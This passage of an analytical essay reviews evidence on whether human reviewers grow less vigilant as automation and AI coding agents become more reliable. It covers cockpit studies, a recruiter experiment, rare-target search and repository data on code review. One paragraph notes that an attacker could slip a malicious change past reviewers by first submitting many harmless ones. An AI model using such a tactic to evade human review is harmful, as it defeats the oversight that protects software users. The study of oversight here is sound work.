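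The results partly answer the objection. If the groups were evenly divided, both faced the same number of failures on average, and participants whose automation varied in reliability caught far more of them without doing worse at anything else. The other participants could therefore probably have caught more failures with little harm to their other tasks. But an unpredictable system is worth watching more closely because each check provides more information, so the best amount of monitoring may have differed between the groups.

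Bailey's results don't meet the standard either, because if the automation fails once in three sessions and flying by hand needs constant attention, it may be right to look at the displays only occasionally. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* reports a flight-simulator study that does meet the standard, and people's monitoring in that study improved with time.

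Accident investigations are even more open to Moray and Inagaki's criticism, because they start from the cases that went wrong. Aerossurance, an aviation consultancy, describes a British review of accidents and near misses among railway track workers in which "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor, recorded in 75% of cases. In one near miss in 2015, a team walked back along a line with trains running because they had done so safely earlier that day. Investigators see few of the walks that end safely, so they cannot tell from accidents and near misses how reckless the habit is.

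The safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones proposed replacing the word with the question of whether the person failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. In code review, this roughly separates reviewers who trust the agent too much from those who decide that checking isn't worth the time.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

An experiment with recruiters is closer to code review, because they judged one case at a time and could take as long as they liked. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each. They decided whom to interview for a software job based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters earned an hourly wage plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

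The experiment randomly assigned recruiters to work alone or with recommendations from an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or more than 99% of the time. The instructions stated these figures. Recruiters practised on twelve applications with feedback, eight of them with the AI's help, and then assessed 32 without feedback.

In Dell'Acqua's model, a better AI can lead to worse decisions. A recruiter can either accept the AI's view of a candidate or make the effort to find out the truth. A useless AI leaves so much doubt that the recruiter always makes the effort and is always right, while a perfect AI makes the effort unnecessary. When the AI is between these extremes, the recruiter sometimes accepts a confident but mistaken recommendation, though, as in Lijo's model, not through carelessness.

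The results below are for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. Each AI group's figure is the average for recruiters working alone plus the estimated effect for that group.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | 99% AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
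| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

The clearest effect was that recruiters with the 75% AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI or with none. The groups did not differ significantly in how many times they clicked to reveal parts of an application. The better AI therefore didn't make recruiters lazier than they would have been alone, but the weaker AI made them work longer, perhaps because they had to weigh its advice as well as their own reading.

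The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Recruiters were correct one percentage point more often with the 75% AI than with the 85% AI, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.52). The gap was larger on the scale that accounted for confidence, which ran from 1 for a wrong decision made with extreme confidence to 10 for an equally confident correct one. But that gap was only borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on which recruiter characteristics the analysis adjusted for).

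Collins (2024) critiques the experiment in *Human-AI collaboration*, pointing out that the 85% accurate AI would have done much better without the recruiters, who brought its accuracy down to about 74%. Collins concludes that people should leave simple prediction tasks like this one to the AI.

Arithmetic on the table supports that reading. Because there were only two options, every override either corrected a mistake or spoiled a correct recommendation. Recruiters overrode the 85% AI in about 26 cases out of 100 and made 11 fewer correct decisions than the AI alone. They must therefore have corrected about eight of its 15 mistakes and spoiled about 18 of its 85 correct recommendations. Recruiters trusted even the 99% AI too little, overriding about 15 of every 100 recommendations, nearly all of them correct.

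By the same calculation, recruiters with the 75% AI would have corrected about 24 of its 25 mistakes, which is hard to believe because recruiters working alone got 28 decisions in 100 wrong. They also followed its advice in only 53% of cases, less often than expected if they had ignored it. Two judges who are right 72% and 75% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, agree in about 61% of cases. Perhaps these recruiters deliberately disagreed with the AI, or perhaps the measure of following advice is narrower than simple agreement. Dell'Acqua doesn't report how many of each AI's mistakes the recruiters corrected, which would show whether a better AI makes people miss more.

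Collins also notes that the two descriptions differed in wording as well as in the percentage. Recruiters were told that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the weaker one had performed "well" and made "some mistakes". They may have reacted to the wording, in which case describing the better AI more cautiously might keep people alert without making the AI worse. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more optimistic about the difference in effort.

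In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the extra time that recruiters with the 75% AI spent on each application fell from 12.5 seconds in the first half of the main task to 7.8 in the second, while their accuracy advantage over unaided recruiters hardly changed. They had probably become more efficient, but a researcher who recorded only their time could have mistaken this for declining care.

The effect of experience depended on how reliable the AI was. Recruiters who had worked with AI advice before spent 16 seconds longer per application with the 75% AI than similar recruiters working alone, and their share of correct decisions was 4.6 percentage points higher. For less experienced recruiters, the differences were 7 seconds and 1.9 points. With the 99% AI, experienced recruiters gained 7.9 points in accuracy, compared with 14.3 for the others. Dell'Acqua attributes this to experienced people relying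 more on their own judgment, which is useful only if the AI makes mistakes that they can recognise.

The recruiter experiment therefore roughly meets Moray and Inagaki's standard, because it has a simple benchmark: the AI's own accuracy, which anyone could match by accepting every recommendation. Recruiters with the 85% AI fell short of that benchmark because they intervened too much. They might have beaten it by checking more carefully, but the results don't show that they could have told the AI's mistakes from its correct answers.

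### What carries over to code review

The cockpit results apply most directly to a developer who supervises several agents as they work. An agent can make a mistake while the developer is looking at another window, much as a pointer moved while participants were steering. A pull request stays available until somebody reads it, so reviewers may skim it, but they do not miss a defect because it was visible for only ten seconds. They can also read a faulty line without seeing what is wrong with it, whereas a displaced pointer is obvious to anyone who looks. The cockpit experiments are therefore better evidence about whether people check the automation's work than about whether they recognize a defect when they read it.

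Recruiters judged separate cases, as code reviewers do, but they could not test a candidate's mathematics. A code reviewer can run the code, write another test or ask the agent to explain a change. Effort is therefore more likely to reveal the right answer in code review than it was in recruiting, so Dell'Acqua's theory may fit code review better than it fits the experiment that tested it. If so, a reviewer who puts in less effort could lose more accuracy than the recruiters could.

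Most reviewers have their own code to write, and may be directing agents at the same time. The finding that people monitored well when they had nothing else to do suggests that setting aside time for review could help. But checking in that task meant glancing at four gauges, and undivided attention may help less with finding a subtle security flaw.

The experiments were also short. Participants in the cockpit study spent two hours with the automation, and Dell'Acqua hired the recruiters for one hour. Over months, a developer has more time to get used to an agent, but also more time to hear about defects that got past review. Short experiments also cannot detect loss of skill. In another part of the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time and found no lasting loss of performance when people went back to doing it manually. That is weak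 evidence that developers would keep their skills after months without writing code.

Coding agents don't have constant reliability either. They do better on some tasks than others, and companies replace them with new versions every few months. In the cockpit, changing reliability kept people alert, but there the number of failures more than tripled or fell by more than two thirds every ten minutes. Successive versions of an agent mostly make fewer errors, which gives reviewers repeated reasons to relax. If a new version brought back an old flaw, reviewers used to a steady agent could be as slow to react as the participants who adjusted too little when the automation broke down completely. Integer overflow, for example, reappeared in code from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

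The recruiters had also been told how often their AI was right, while a code reviewer usually has to guess an agent's error rate. They spent less time working with the better AI because they knew it was more reliable, so the shorter time isn't evidence of over-trust. Lijo's experiment did create over-trust by misstating the error rate, but its reviewers were AI models.

Most of these systems failed more often than a good coding agent probably does. The better cockpit automation missed one malfunction in eight, and the 85% accurate AI was wrong about one candidate in seven, while Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found later fixes for only 4.5% of merged agent pull requests. Bailey's single-failure study comes closer to such conditions. But like every comparison between more and less reliable systems, it is limited because people using the more reliable system have both more reason to trust it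 and fewer failures to find, and people tend to overlook rare targets even when looking for them.

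## Experiments on finding rare errors

People miss a larger share of the targets they search for when those targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. It occurs even when people search without automated help. If it extends to code review, reviewers will miss a larger share of the defects in an agent's code as those defects become rarer, even if they trust the agent no more than before.

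### Rare targets in pictures, luggage and mammograms

In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searching pictures somewhat like baggage scans missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), had participants look for a tool among up to 18 photographs of objects, with three levels of prevalence and no time limit. The researchers warned participants that tools would be rare and told them not to slip into answering "absent" automatically, but participants still missed more tools as tools became rarer. *Errors in Low Prevalence Visual Search* (2010) reports the same pattern for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage.

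The effect also seems to occur among professionals doing their real jobs. Over nine months, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing the added cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, they missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six readers in the laboratory.

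The clinic and the laboratory differed in consequences as well as prevalence. Reporting a cancer in the laboratory did not affect a patient, which may have made the radiologists more willing to report one. Evans and colleagues reply that the radiologists should, if anything, have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real.

| Search task | Prevalence | Share of targets missed | Targets missed per 1,000 cases |
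|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures like baggage scans (2005) | 50% | 7% | 35 |
| | 1% | 30% | 3 |
| Tools among other objects | 50% | 10% | 50 |
| | 10% | 19% | 19 |
| | 2% | 31% | 6 |
| Weapons in luggage X-rays | 50% | 18% | 90 |
| | 1% | 40% | 4 |
| Cancers in mammograms | 50% | 12% | 60 |
| | about 1% | 30% | 3 |

In all four experiments, the share of targets missed rose by a smaller factor than prevalence fell, so people missed fewer targets in total. If code review works the same way, the prevalence effect alone would not make reviewed code worse overall as agents improve.

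Detection can fall much further when targets are extremely rare. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players inspect simulated X-rays of luggage. According to APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, which draws on about 200 million searches, players spotted items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases, but items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time in only 27%. The relation was logarithmic, so detection fell by about the same number of percentage points each time an item's frequency halved. Players had little practice with the rarest items, so they may also have found them harder to recognise.

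Players in the game searched for 78 kinds of illegal item at once, but their chance of detecting a particular item still depended on how often that item appeared. Likewise, a code reviewer who often finds defects could still miss a kind that almost never occurs. For example, a reviewer might very rarely see an integer overflow even if one change in twenty contains some defect.

### Malicious emails

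Checking email is closer to code review, because the reader has to judge what a text means. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had participants handle 300 emails in a simulated clerical job involving sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* describes a separate group of participants for each level. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy again fell logarithmically as attacks became rarer. Each participant at the 1% level faced only three attacks, so the result depends on pooling many people's answers.

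Sawyer and Hancock use the term "prevalence paradox" for the implication that the more attacks an automatic filter removes, the more likely the person checking what gets through is to miss the remaining ones. Code reviewers could be in the same position if agents make fewer mistakes, or if automated tests remove most mistakes before anyone reads the code. Sawyer and Hancock also consider deliberately making an adversary more likely to miss attacks in this way. An attacker could do this to code reviewers by submitting many harmless changes before a malicious one.

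### A stricter criterion or a shorter search

Reviewers who miss more defects may have become less willing to call something a defect, or may have stopped looking sooner. Signal detection theory helps to separate these explanations because it distinguishes between how well people can tell targets from non-targets and how readily they say "target".

A reviewer's decisions can be modelled by assuming that every change arouses some suspicion. Faulty changes arouse more on average, but the two ranges overlap because some defects look harmless and some sound code looks odd. The reviewer flags a change if the suspicion exceeds a level called the criterion. Sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the average suspicion for faulty changes and for sound ones, measured in standard deviations. A reviewer who raises the criterion gives fewer false alarms and misses more defects, but sensitivity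 stays the same.

Suppose that suspicion averages 0 for sound changes and 2 for faulty ones, with a standard deviation of 1, so *d*′ is 2. Suppose also that both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that a missed defect does ten times as much harm as a false alarm. The criterion that causes the least total harm is then

criterion = *d*′/2 + ln[(1 − *q*) / (10*q*)] / *d*′

where *q* is the agent's error rate. The best criterion is 0.95 when *q* is 10% and 2.15 when *q* is 1%. The results are as follows:

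| Error rate and criterion | Share of defects missed | Share of sound changes flagged | Defects missed per 1,000 changes | False alarms per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, criterion 0.95 | 15% | 17% | 15 | 155 |
| 1%, criterion still 0.95 | 15% | 17% | 1.5 | 170 |
| 1%, criterion raised to 2.15 | 56% | 2% | 5.6 | 16 |

The reviewer's ability to tell good code from bad is the same in every row, but raising the criterion almost quadruples the share of defects missed. Keeping the old criterion would catch about four more defects per 1,000 changes but raise about 154 more false alarms. With the harms assumed here, the higher criterion is right, just as less checking can be right in Lijo's model. If a missed defect did a hundred times as much harm as a false alarm, the reviewer should be much more willing to flag changes. Evans and colleagues similarly think that caution about reporting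 rare things is usually wise, but may not be in cancer screening.

In Lijo's model, the mechanism is that people stop searching sooner. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, describe a theory by Wolfe and Van Wert in which people who search for rare targets both give up sooner and are less willing to say that they have found one.

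There is evidence for both. Many experiments have found that people adopt a stricter criterion when targets are rare, with unchanged sensitivity. The criterion also moves the other way when targets are common, according to an abstract reproduced in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection*. When 98% of simulated bags contained a target, people raised more false alarms. They took much longer to answer "absent" but were no quicker to answer "present", so they were not simply rushing the usual answer.

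Eye tracking provides the best evidence for early stopping. The review *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people look at fewer objects as targets become rarer. In one experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), participants searched 24 letters for either of two targets, which appeared in a fifth of the displays. When they correctly answered that there was no target, they had looked at only 16 or 17 of the letters on average. They missed 32% of the targets, and had never looked at more than half of the ones they missed. However, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* disputes the early-stopping explanation for moving displays.

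The mammography results fit a combination of the two. The radiologists wrongly reported 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that chance could explain. Combined with the misses, these rates imply a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity in the clinic, with a *d*′ of about 1.4 there and 1.8 in the laboratory. An incomplete search would reduce sensitivity, because radiologists don't suspect a cancer they never look at. But other differences between the clinic and the laboratory could also reduce it.

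Fleck and Mitroff suggested a simpler cause: people see the target but press the wrong key out of habit. They let half of their 20 participants correct the previous answer. This group missed 4%, 10% and 10% of the tools as tools became rarer, and the differences were not statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff therefore doubted that rarity explains misses in radiology, where readers typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. The mammography experiment six years later suggests that the effect can persist even when people search more slowly.

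### How feedback changes the criterion

Feedback partly determines whether people become stricter about what they call a target when targets become rare. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed people dots on a scale from purple to blue and asked whether each was blue. Partway through, they cut the share of dots from the blue half of the scale from 50% to 10%. People who were told after each answer whether they were right then called fewer ambiguous dots blue, while people who got no feedback called more of them blue. Sensitivity hardly changed in either case. Lyu and colleagues explain that when targets are rare, a larger share of people's mistakes are false alarms, and feedback makes people notice this.

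Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar pattern when people searched for a letter T among Ls. With feedback, people missed more targets at 20% prevalence than at 80%. Without feedback, prevalence had no reliable effect on misses, but people gave more false alarms when targets were rare. Fleck and Mitroff found more misses when targets were rare even though they gave no feedback. Their rarest targets were ten times as rare as Cox's, and participants read a message before each set of trials stating how common targets would be, so they did not need feedback to know when targets were rare.

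In code review, code authors often object quickly to a mistaken comment, while a missed flaw may go unnoticed for months or forever. Reviewers may therefore learn more about their false alarms than about their misses, which could make them too reluctant to flag suspicious lines. Reviewers who get little feedback of either kind might instead start treating trivial flaws as defects once serious defects become rare. They could then write as many comments as before while finding fewer serious defects.

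### What restored detection

Slowing people down did not help. In the luggage experiment, participants received a warning when they answered "absent" too fast. They took about 0.7 seconds longer but still missed 40% of the weapons at 2% prevalence. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that people in such experiments may wait before they start searching. A minimum review time for pull requests could fail for the same reason. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* reports that showing people which parts of a picture they had not yet looked at did not help either.

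In the luggage experiment, pairs of searchers did only slightly better than individuals, because both people tended to miss the same extra targets at low prevalence. If two people each missed 40% of targets independently, both would miss only 16%. Later experiments on double-checking have had mixed results, with some finding a clearer benefit.

In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tested seven ways to help people find rare targets, and only one raised detection, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That method interrupted the task with bursts of trials in which targets were common and participants learned whether each answer was right. The bursts also increased false alarms.

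Becker and colleagues compared showing extra targets in a burst with scattering them through the task. The 102 participants searched for a T, which appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. Both methods improved detection in those displays by similar amounts, and this time false alarms stayed rare. But when people had to look for both a T and an O, and every extra target was the same letter, they improved only at finding that letter. In a further experiment, 80% of the extra targets were one letter and 20% the other. Detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the more common letter and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, though the second increase could be chance.

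The extra targets raised detection even when nothing marked them as extra and participants got no feedback on them, so the benefit seems to come mainly from making a target seem more common. If this carries over to code, planting known errors would mostly help reviewers find errors of the same kind. Planting errors may also be no better than adding a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram.

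Other remedies work on motivation. Kunar and colleagues falsely told untrained participants that they were missing about 40% of the cancers in mammograms, when most people missed 20%. Participants then missed fewer cancers but gave more false alarms. They were no better at telling cancers from normal mammograms, only more willing to report a cancer. False feedback about both kinds of mistake did not reduce misses. Signing a pledge to do their best helped people searching for letters but not for cancers, while stressing the medical importance of the task did help with cancers. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when monetary rewards were unequal, though prevalence affected their performance more than reward did.

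### How code review differs

No experiment appears to have varied how often errors occur in code or other AI output and measured what share of them human reviewers caught. Lijo's experiment with AI reviewers comes closest, but it tested when a reviewer stops, not how readily it calls something an error. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing suggestions also apply to autonomous actions.

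One experiment on code review resembles the work on extra targets. In *Primers or Reminders?*, 85 developers reviewed code, and some of them could see an earlier reviewer's comment about a bug. Those who saw a comment about a type of bug that reviewers don't normally consider were more likely to find another bug of that type, and no better or worse at finding other types. Code reviewers, too, seem to find more of what they have a reason to expect, although this experiment did not vary how common the bugs were.

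Defects in code have no characteristic appearance, and some are omissions, such as a missing permission check. Searching longer may therefore help code reviewers less than it helps people searching pictures, and knowledge of the program may matter more. Eye tracking could show whether a reviewer looked at a line but not whether they understood it.

Automated tests catch the same errors no matter how rare they are, so the prevalence effect matters most for defects that tests do not cover, including many security flaws. But tests also make defects rarer in the code that reaches reviewers, and passing tests give reviewers a reason to expect no defects.

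Code reviewers can take more time than Fleck and Mitroff's participants, who worked through 1,400 displays in about 80 minutes. A reviewer can spend an hour on one change and withdraw an approval before the merge, so hasty key presses should cause few missed errors. Reviewers could still miss errors because they demand stronger evidence before reporting one or stop searching too early, as the radiologists may have done.

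Code reviewers also have fewer chances to learn how rare defects are. Someone who reviews ten changes a day from an agent with a 1% error rate sees a faulty one about every two weeks, and may not recognise it. Their expectations probably depend more on the agent's reputation and a few memorable failures, so the effect could take longer to appear than in a laboratory. Permission prompts are closer to the laboratory task, because users give the same quick answer many times and may pay less attention as a session goes on.

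## Comments, review time and unreviewed merges in public repositories

Unlike the laboratory experiments, records of real code review don't show how many errors reviewers missed. GitHub logs who opened a pull request, who reviewed it, what they wrote and when somebody merged it, but not how many defects it contained or how carefully anyone read it. Most field studies therefore use easily recorded proxies for scrutiny or detection.

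### Five proxies

| Proxy | What it records | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of changes reviewed | Whether anybody submitted a review | Project rules, who counts as a reviewer, discussion outside GitHub |
| Inline comments per thousand lines | Remarks that reviewers attach to particular lines | Length of the changes, quality of the code, tools that catch problems first |
| Time to first review | The wait between opening a pull request and the first review | Reviewers' workload, time zones, priorities |
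| Time to merge | The whole period from opening to merging | Waiting, test runs, revisions, release schedules |
| Active reading time | Minutes a reviewer spends looking at the change | Difficulty of the code, familiarity with it, better tools, a window left open |

An hour's study and a one-second approval both count as a review, so the share of changes reviewed can hold steady while scrutiny falls sharply. Comments show more about what a reviewer noticed, but their number also depends on how many mistakes the code contains. If an agent makes half as many mistakes and reviewers catch the same share of them, they will write fewer comments. The time reviewers spend actively reading is the closest measure of scrutiny, but GitHub doesn't publish it.

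*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a repository study in which people commenting on AI-written pull requests were often steering the agent rather than independently reviewing its code. It also cites a study of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. The extra rounds could mean closer scrutiny, worse code, or developers using the review page to give the agent its next instruction.

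### AI research projects before and after coding agents

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues for testing whether developers understand the code they are responsible for. As part of that argument, it compares code review in AI projects before and after coding agents became common, using the first quarter of 2024 as the baseline and October 2025 to June 2026 as the later period. The sample covers 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. To treat old and new pull requests equally, the researchers counted only reviews, comments and merges within eight weeks of a pull request's opening.

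A change counted as AI-written if it carried a trace of a coding agent, such as a "Generated with Claude Code" note, an agent's account name or a branch name typical of agents. No change in the baseline quarter carried such a trace, though developers were already using chatbots and code completion. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests did. The true share is higher, because some tools, including the command-line version of Codex, leave no trace by default.

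The table leaves out accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in any quarter studied. Its last two rows come from dividing the monthly totals that Bodkin and colleagues publish.

| | Early 2024, no AI detected | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged changes reviewed by another person | 78% | 79% | 71% |
| Inline comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
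| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Inline comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

People reviewed changes without detected AI about as often as before. They reviewed AI changes somewhat less often than those, with a median monthly gap of 8 percentage points, but the gap depends on the weighting. The table counts every change equally, so the busiest repositories affect its figures most. When Bodkin and colleagues instead weighted each repository by its number of core contributors, both review rates for June 2026 were 78%.

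By June 2026, comments per thousand lines were at 46% of the early 2024 rate for changes without detected AI, and at 36% of the same baseline for AI changes. This ratio falls when changes get longer, even if reviewers leave the same number of comments on each one. For example, three comments amount to ten per thousand lines on a 300-line change but five on a 600-line change.

Changes got much longer. If reviewers had kept writing 1.45 comments per change, the extra length alone would have cut the rate from 3.96 to 2.40 for changes without detected AI and to 1.88 for AI changes, which is most of the fall in both groups. The rest came from comments per change, which fell by about a quarter in both groups. In June 2026, AI changes received as many comments each as other changes, and fewer per line only because they were longer.

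Longer changes may still mean worse review. If defects grow in proportion to lines, a reviewer who makes the same number of comments on twice as much code is probably catching a smaller share of the defects, and longer changes are known to be harder to review. But Bodkin and colleagues counted every line, including automatically generated files and copies of outside libraries, which reviewers have good reason to skip. Even with each change capped at 20,000 lines, one change of that size adds as many lines to the total as 55 average changes from early 2024.

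The trend within the later period is also hard to reconcile with reviewers steadily becoming less careful. Between October 2025 and June 2026, comments per thousand lines of AI changes fell by about a third, but comments per AI change varied between roughly 0.8 and 1.3 from month to month, with no clear direction.

The comment rate also fell for changes with no detected AI use. By October 2025, it had dropped to 72% of its early 2024 level for these changes, even though only about 3% of all pull requests that quarter showed a trace of an agent. Some of these changes were surely AI-written without a trace. But reviewers may also have had less time for everyone's code, because there was so much more of it. The median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024, and even contributors with no detected AI use submitted 2.3 times as much.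 AI review tools could also have taken over remarks that people used to make, which would lower the rate because it counts only human comments. New projects explain little of the decline, because it was similar in the 332 repositories active throughout.

So the comment data are at least as consistent with heavier workloads as with growing trust in agents. Bodkin and colleagues say the decline suggests reduced attention, but warn that such metrics only help an auditor decide where to look.

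### Where unreviewed merges grew

The pattern was different for the 42 accounts left out of the table, which Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators because they use automation to submit large numbers of pull requests. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged changes in early 2024 but 20% in June 2026. Over the same period, these accounts' share of all merged changes rose from about 5% to 15%.

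In totals from the monthly figures, the share of merged changes that another person had reviewed fell from 76% in early 2024 to 68% in June 2026 across all accounts. Without the fleet operators, it barely moved, from 77.5% to 77.1%. Nearly all of the increase in the share of changes merged without review therefore came from a few dozen accounts.

Whether this is dangerous depends on what those accounts were submitting, because automatic version updates need less reading than new features. Bodkin and colleagues did not classify the submissions or establish how much of this code AI wrote. In the repositories that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of fleet operators' changes in June 2026, so much of the decline comes from projects that joined later or were less active.

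Even when a change was reviewed, the reviewer usually left no record of having examined particular lines. Outside the fleet accounts, only 20% to 26% of merged changes had any inline comment from a person. Most approvals came without comment. In those cases, the reviewer may have read the code carefully and found no problems, or may not have read it at all.

### A broader sample, where coverage improved

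Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* that review of agents' changes was becoming more common. Their paper is mainly a theory of code review drawn from developers' blog posts and online discussions, but it opens with an analysis of GitHub records. They sampled 3,000 repositories that had at least ten stars (users' bookmarks) and had received at least one pull request from an agent and one from a person during a six-month period in 2025. They retrieved the full history of 2,860 of these repositories up to February 2026. Half of the sampled repositories had fewer than about 117 stars, so most are much less prominent than the AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied.

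In May 2025, more than half of the agents' merged changes had no human review. By February 2026 that share had fallen to about 12%, slightly below the rate for human-written changes, which stayed at about 14%. Over the same period, the share of repositories that merged all their agents' changes without review fell from 34% to 13%. If agents were improving over those months, this trend is the opposite of what we would expect if review simply declined as agents improved.

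The share of agent changes merged without review could also have fallen because different projects began using agents. In the median repository, this share was close to zero in every month, so the high early overall share came from a minority of projects that merged many unreviewed changes. If the projects that adopted agents later were more cautious, the overall share would fall even if no project changed its habits. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, 2026) avoided this problem by following the same reviewers over time, and found that they approved more and commented less.

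Projects that skipped reviews seem to have been selective about which agent changes they left unreviewed. Agents' changes to tests went unreviewed 69% of the time, reorganisations of existing code 41% and bug fixes 25%, while the rates for human changes differed little by type. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as projects sorting changes by perceived risk. That is sensible if a faulty test does less harm than a faulty fix, but reviewers often rely on passing tests to judge later changes, so a bad test can let defects through elsewhere.

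### Who counts as a reviewer

When a developer asks an agent for a change and then checks the result, that could count as an independent review of the agent's work or as an author checking their own. Agarwal and colleagues show that the choice reverses one of their main findings. They calculated how each project's merged changes were reviewed, then averaged across projects:

| People involved in the review | Agent changes | Human changes |
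|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agent changes get more or less independent review than human ones depends on who counts as the author. If the author is the developer who invoked the agent, a second person looked at about 25% of agent changes, roughly half the 48% rate for human changes. If the author is the agent, the same data show that someone other than the author looked at 65.5% of agent changes, more than a third above the human rate.

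The developer who prompted the agent did not write the code and may read it with fresh eyes. But they also chose the task and the approach, want the change merged, and may share the misunderstanding that caused the agent's mistake. A colleague is more likely to ask whether the change should be made.

The percentages in the table also differ from the monthly trend because of weighting. An average across projects counts a hobby project with five changes as much as a project with five thousand, and it includes the early months, when most agent changes went unreviewed. As a result, the share of agent changes without a review is 34.5% in one calculation and about 12% in another.

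Differences of this kind explain much of the apparent conflict between the two repository studies:

| | Bodkin and colleagues | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | Prominent AI organisations | Public repositories already using agents |
| Period | Early 2024, then October 2025 to June 2026 | Mainly May 2025 to February 2026 |
| Main weighting | Every change equally | Both every change and every project equally |
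| A change counts as reviewed if | An account other than the author's reviewed it | Any person took part, including the author |
| Coverage of agents' changes | Mostly 62% to 79%, no clear trend | Rose from under 50% to about 88% |

Bodkin and colleagues have no data for mid-2025, when agents' changes were most likely to go unreviewed in the other sample. Their stricter definition also excludes most cases where a developer checks their own agent's work. Agarwal and colleagues found that review by a second person grew only modestly. Much of the improvement therefore came from developers starting to leave some record of checking their own agents' work.

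The two studies differ less in how they labelled code as AI-written or human. Both teams identified agents from account names, branch names and information attached to commits, which are saved sets of changes. They therefore put some AI-written code in the human group, because it lacked these signs. They may also have put some human code in the agent group, since anybody can start a branch name with "claude/". When Bodkin and colleagues checked a sample of changes identified only by branch name, they could confirm an agent's involvement for 95% of the Codex branches but only 42% of the Claude ones. This hardly affected their estimate of total AI use, because they had identified few changes by the doubtful names alone.

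### Waiting is not reading

Agents' changes took longer to merge as coverage improved. In the sample that Agarwal and colleagues studied, the median time to merge for agents' changes rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to between two and three hours in early 2026, and the median for human changes rose from about five hours to eight. Reviewers may have been reading agents' code more carefully, or the changes may have waited longer before anyone opened them.

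Commercial measurements have the same ambiguity. GitHub's *Add review cycles and time to adoption phases in the usage API* (2026) describes a metric that lets companies compare review speed at different stages of AI adoption. It measures the median number of minutes from a pull request's creation to its first review, a period that could pass without the reviewer looking at the code.

LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) measures how long pull requests wait for a reviewer separately from how long the review then takes. LinearB sells software for measuring developers' productivity, and its benchmarks cover 8.1 million pull requests. AI-written pull requests waited 4.6 times as long for a reviewer, but reviewers then finished with them twice as fast. The faster reviews could mean that reviewers were hasty. They could also reflect quick rejections, since developers accepted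 only 32.7% of AI pull requests, compared with 84.4% of manual ones. The report's review times also measure elapsed time, not reading time. In the slowest 40% of organisations, a review takes more than 24 hours, longer than anyone would spend reading a typical change.

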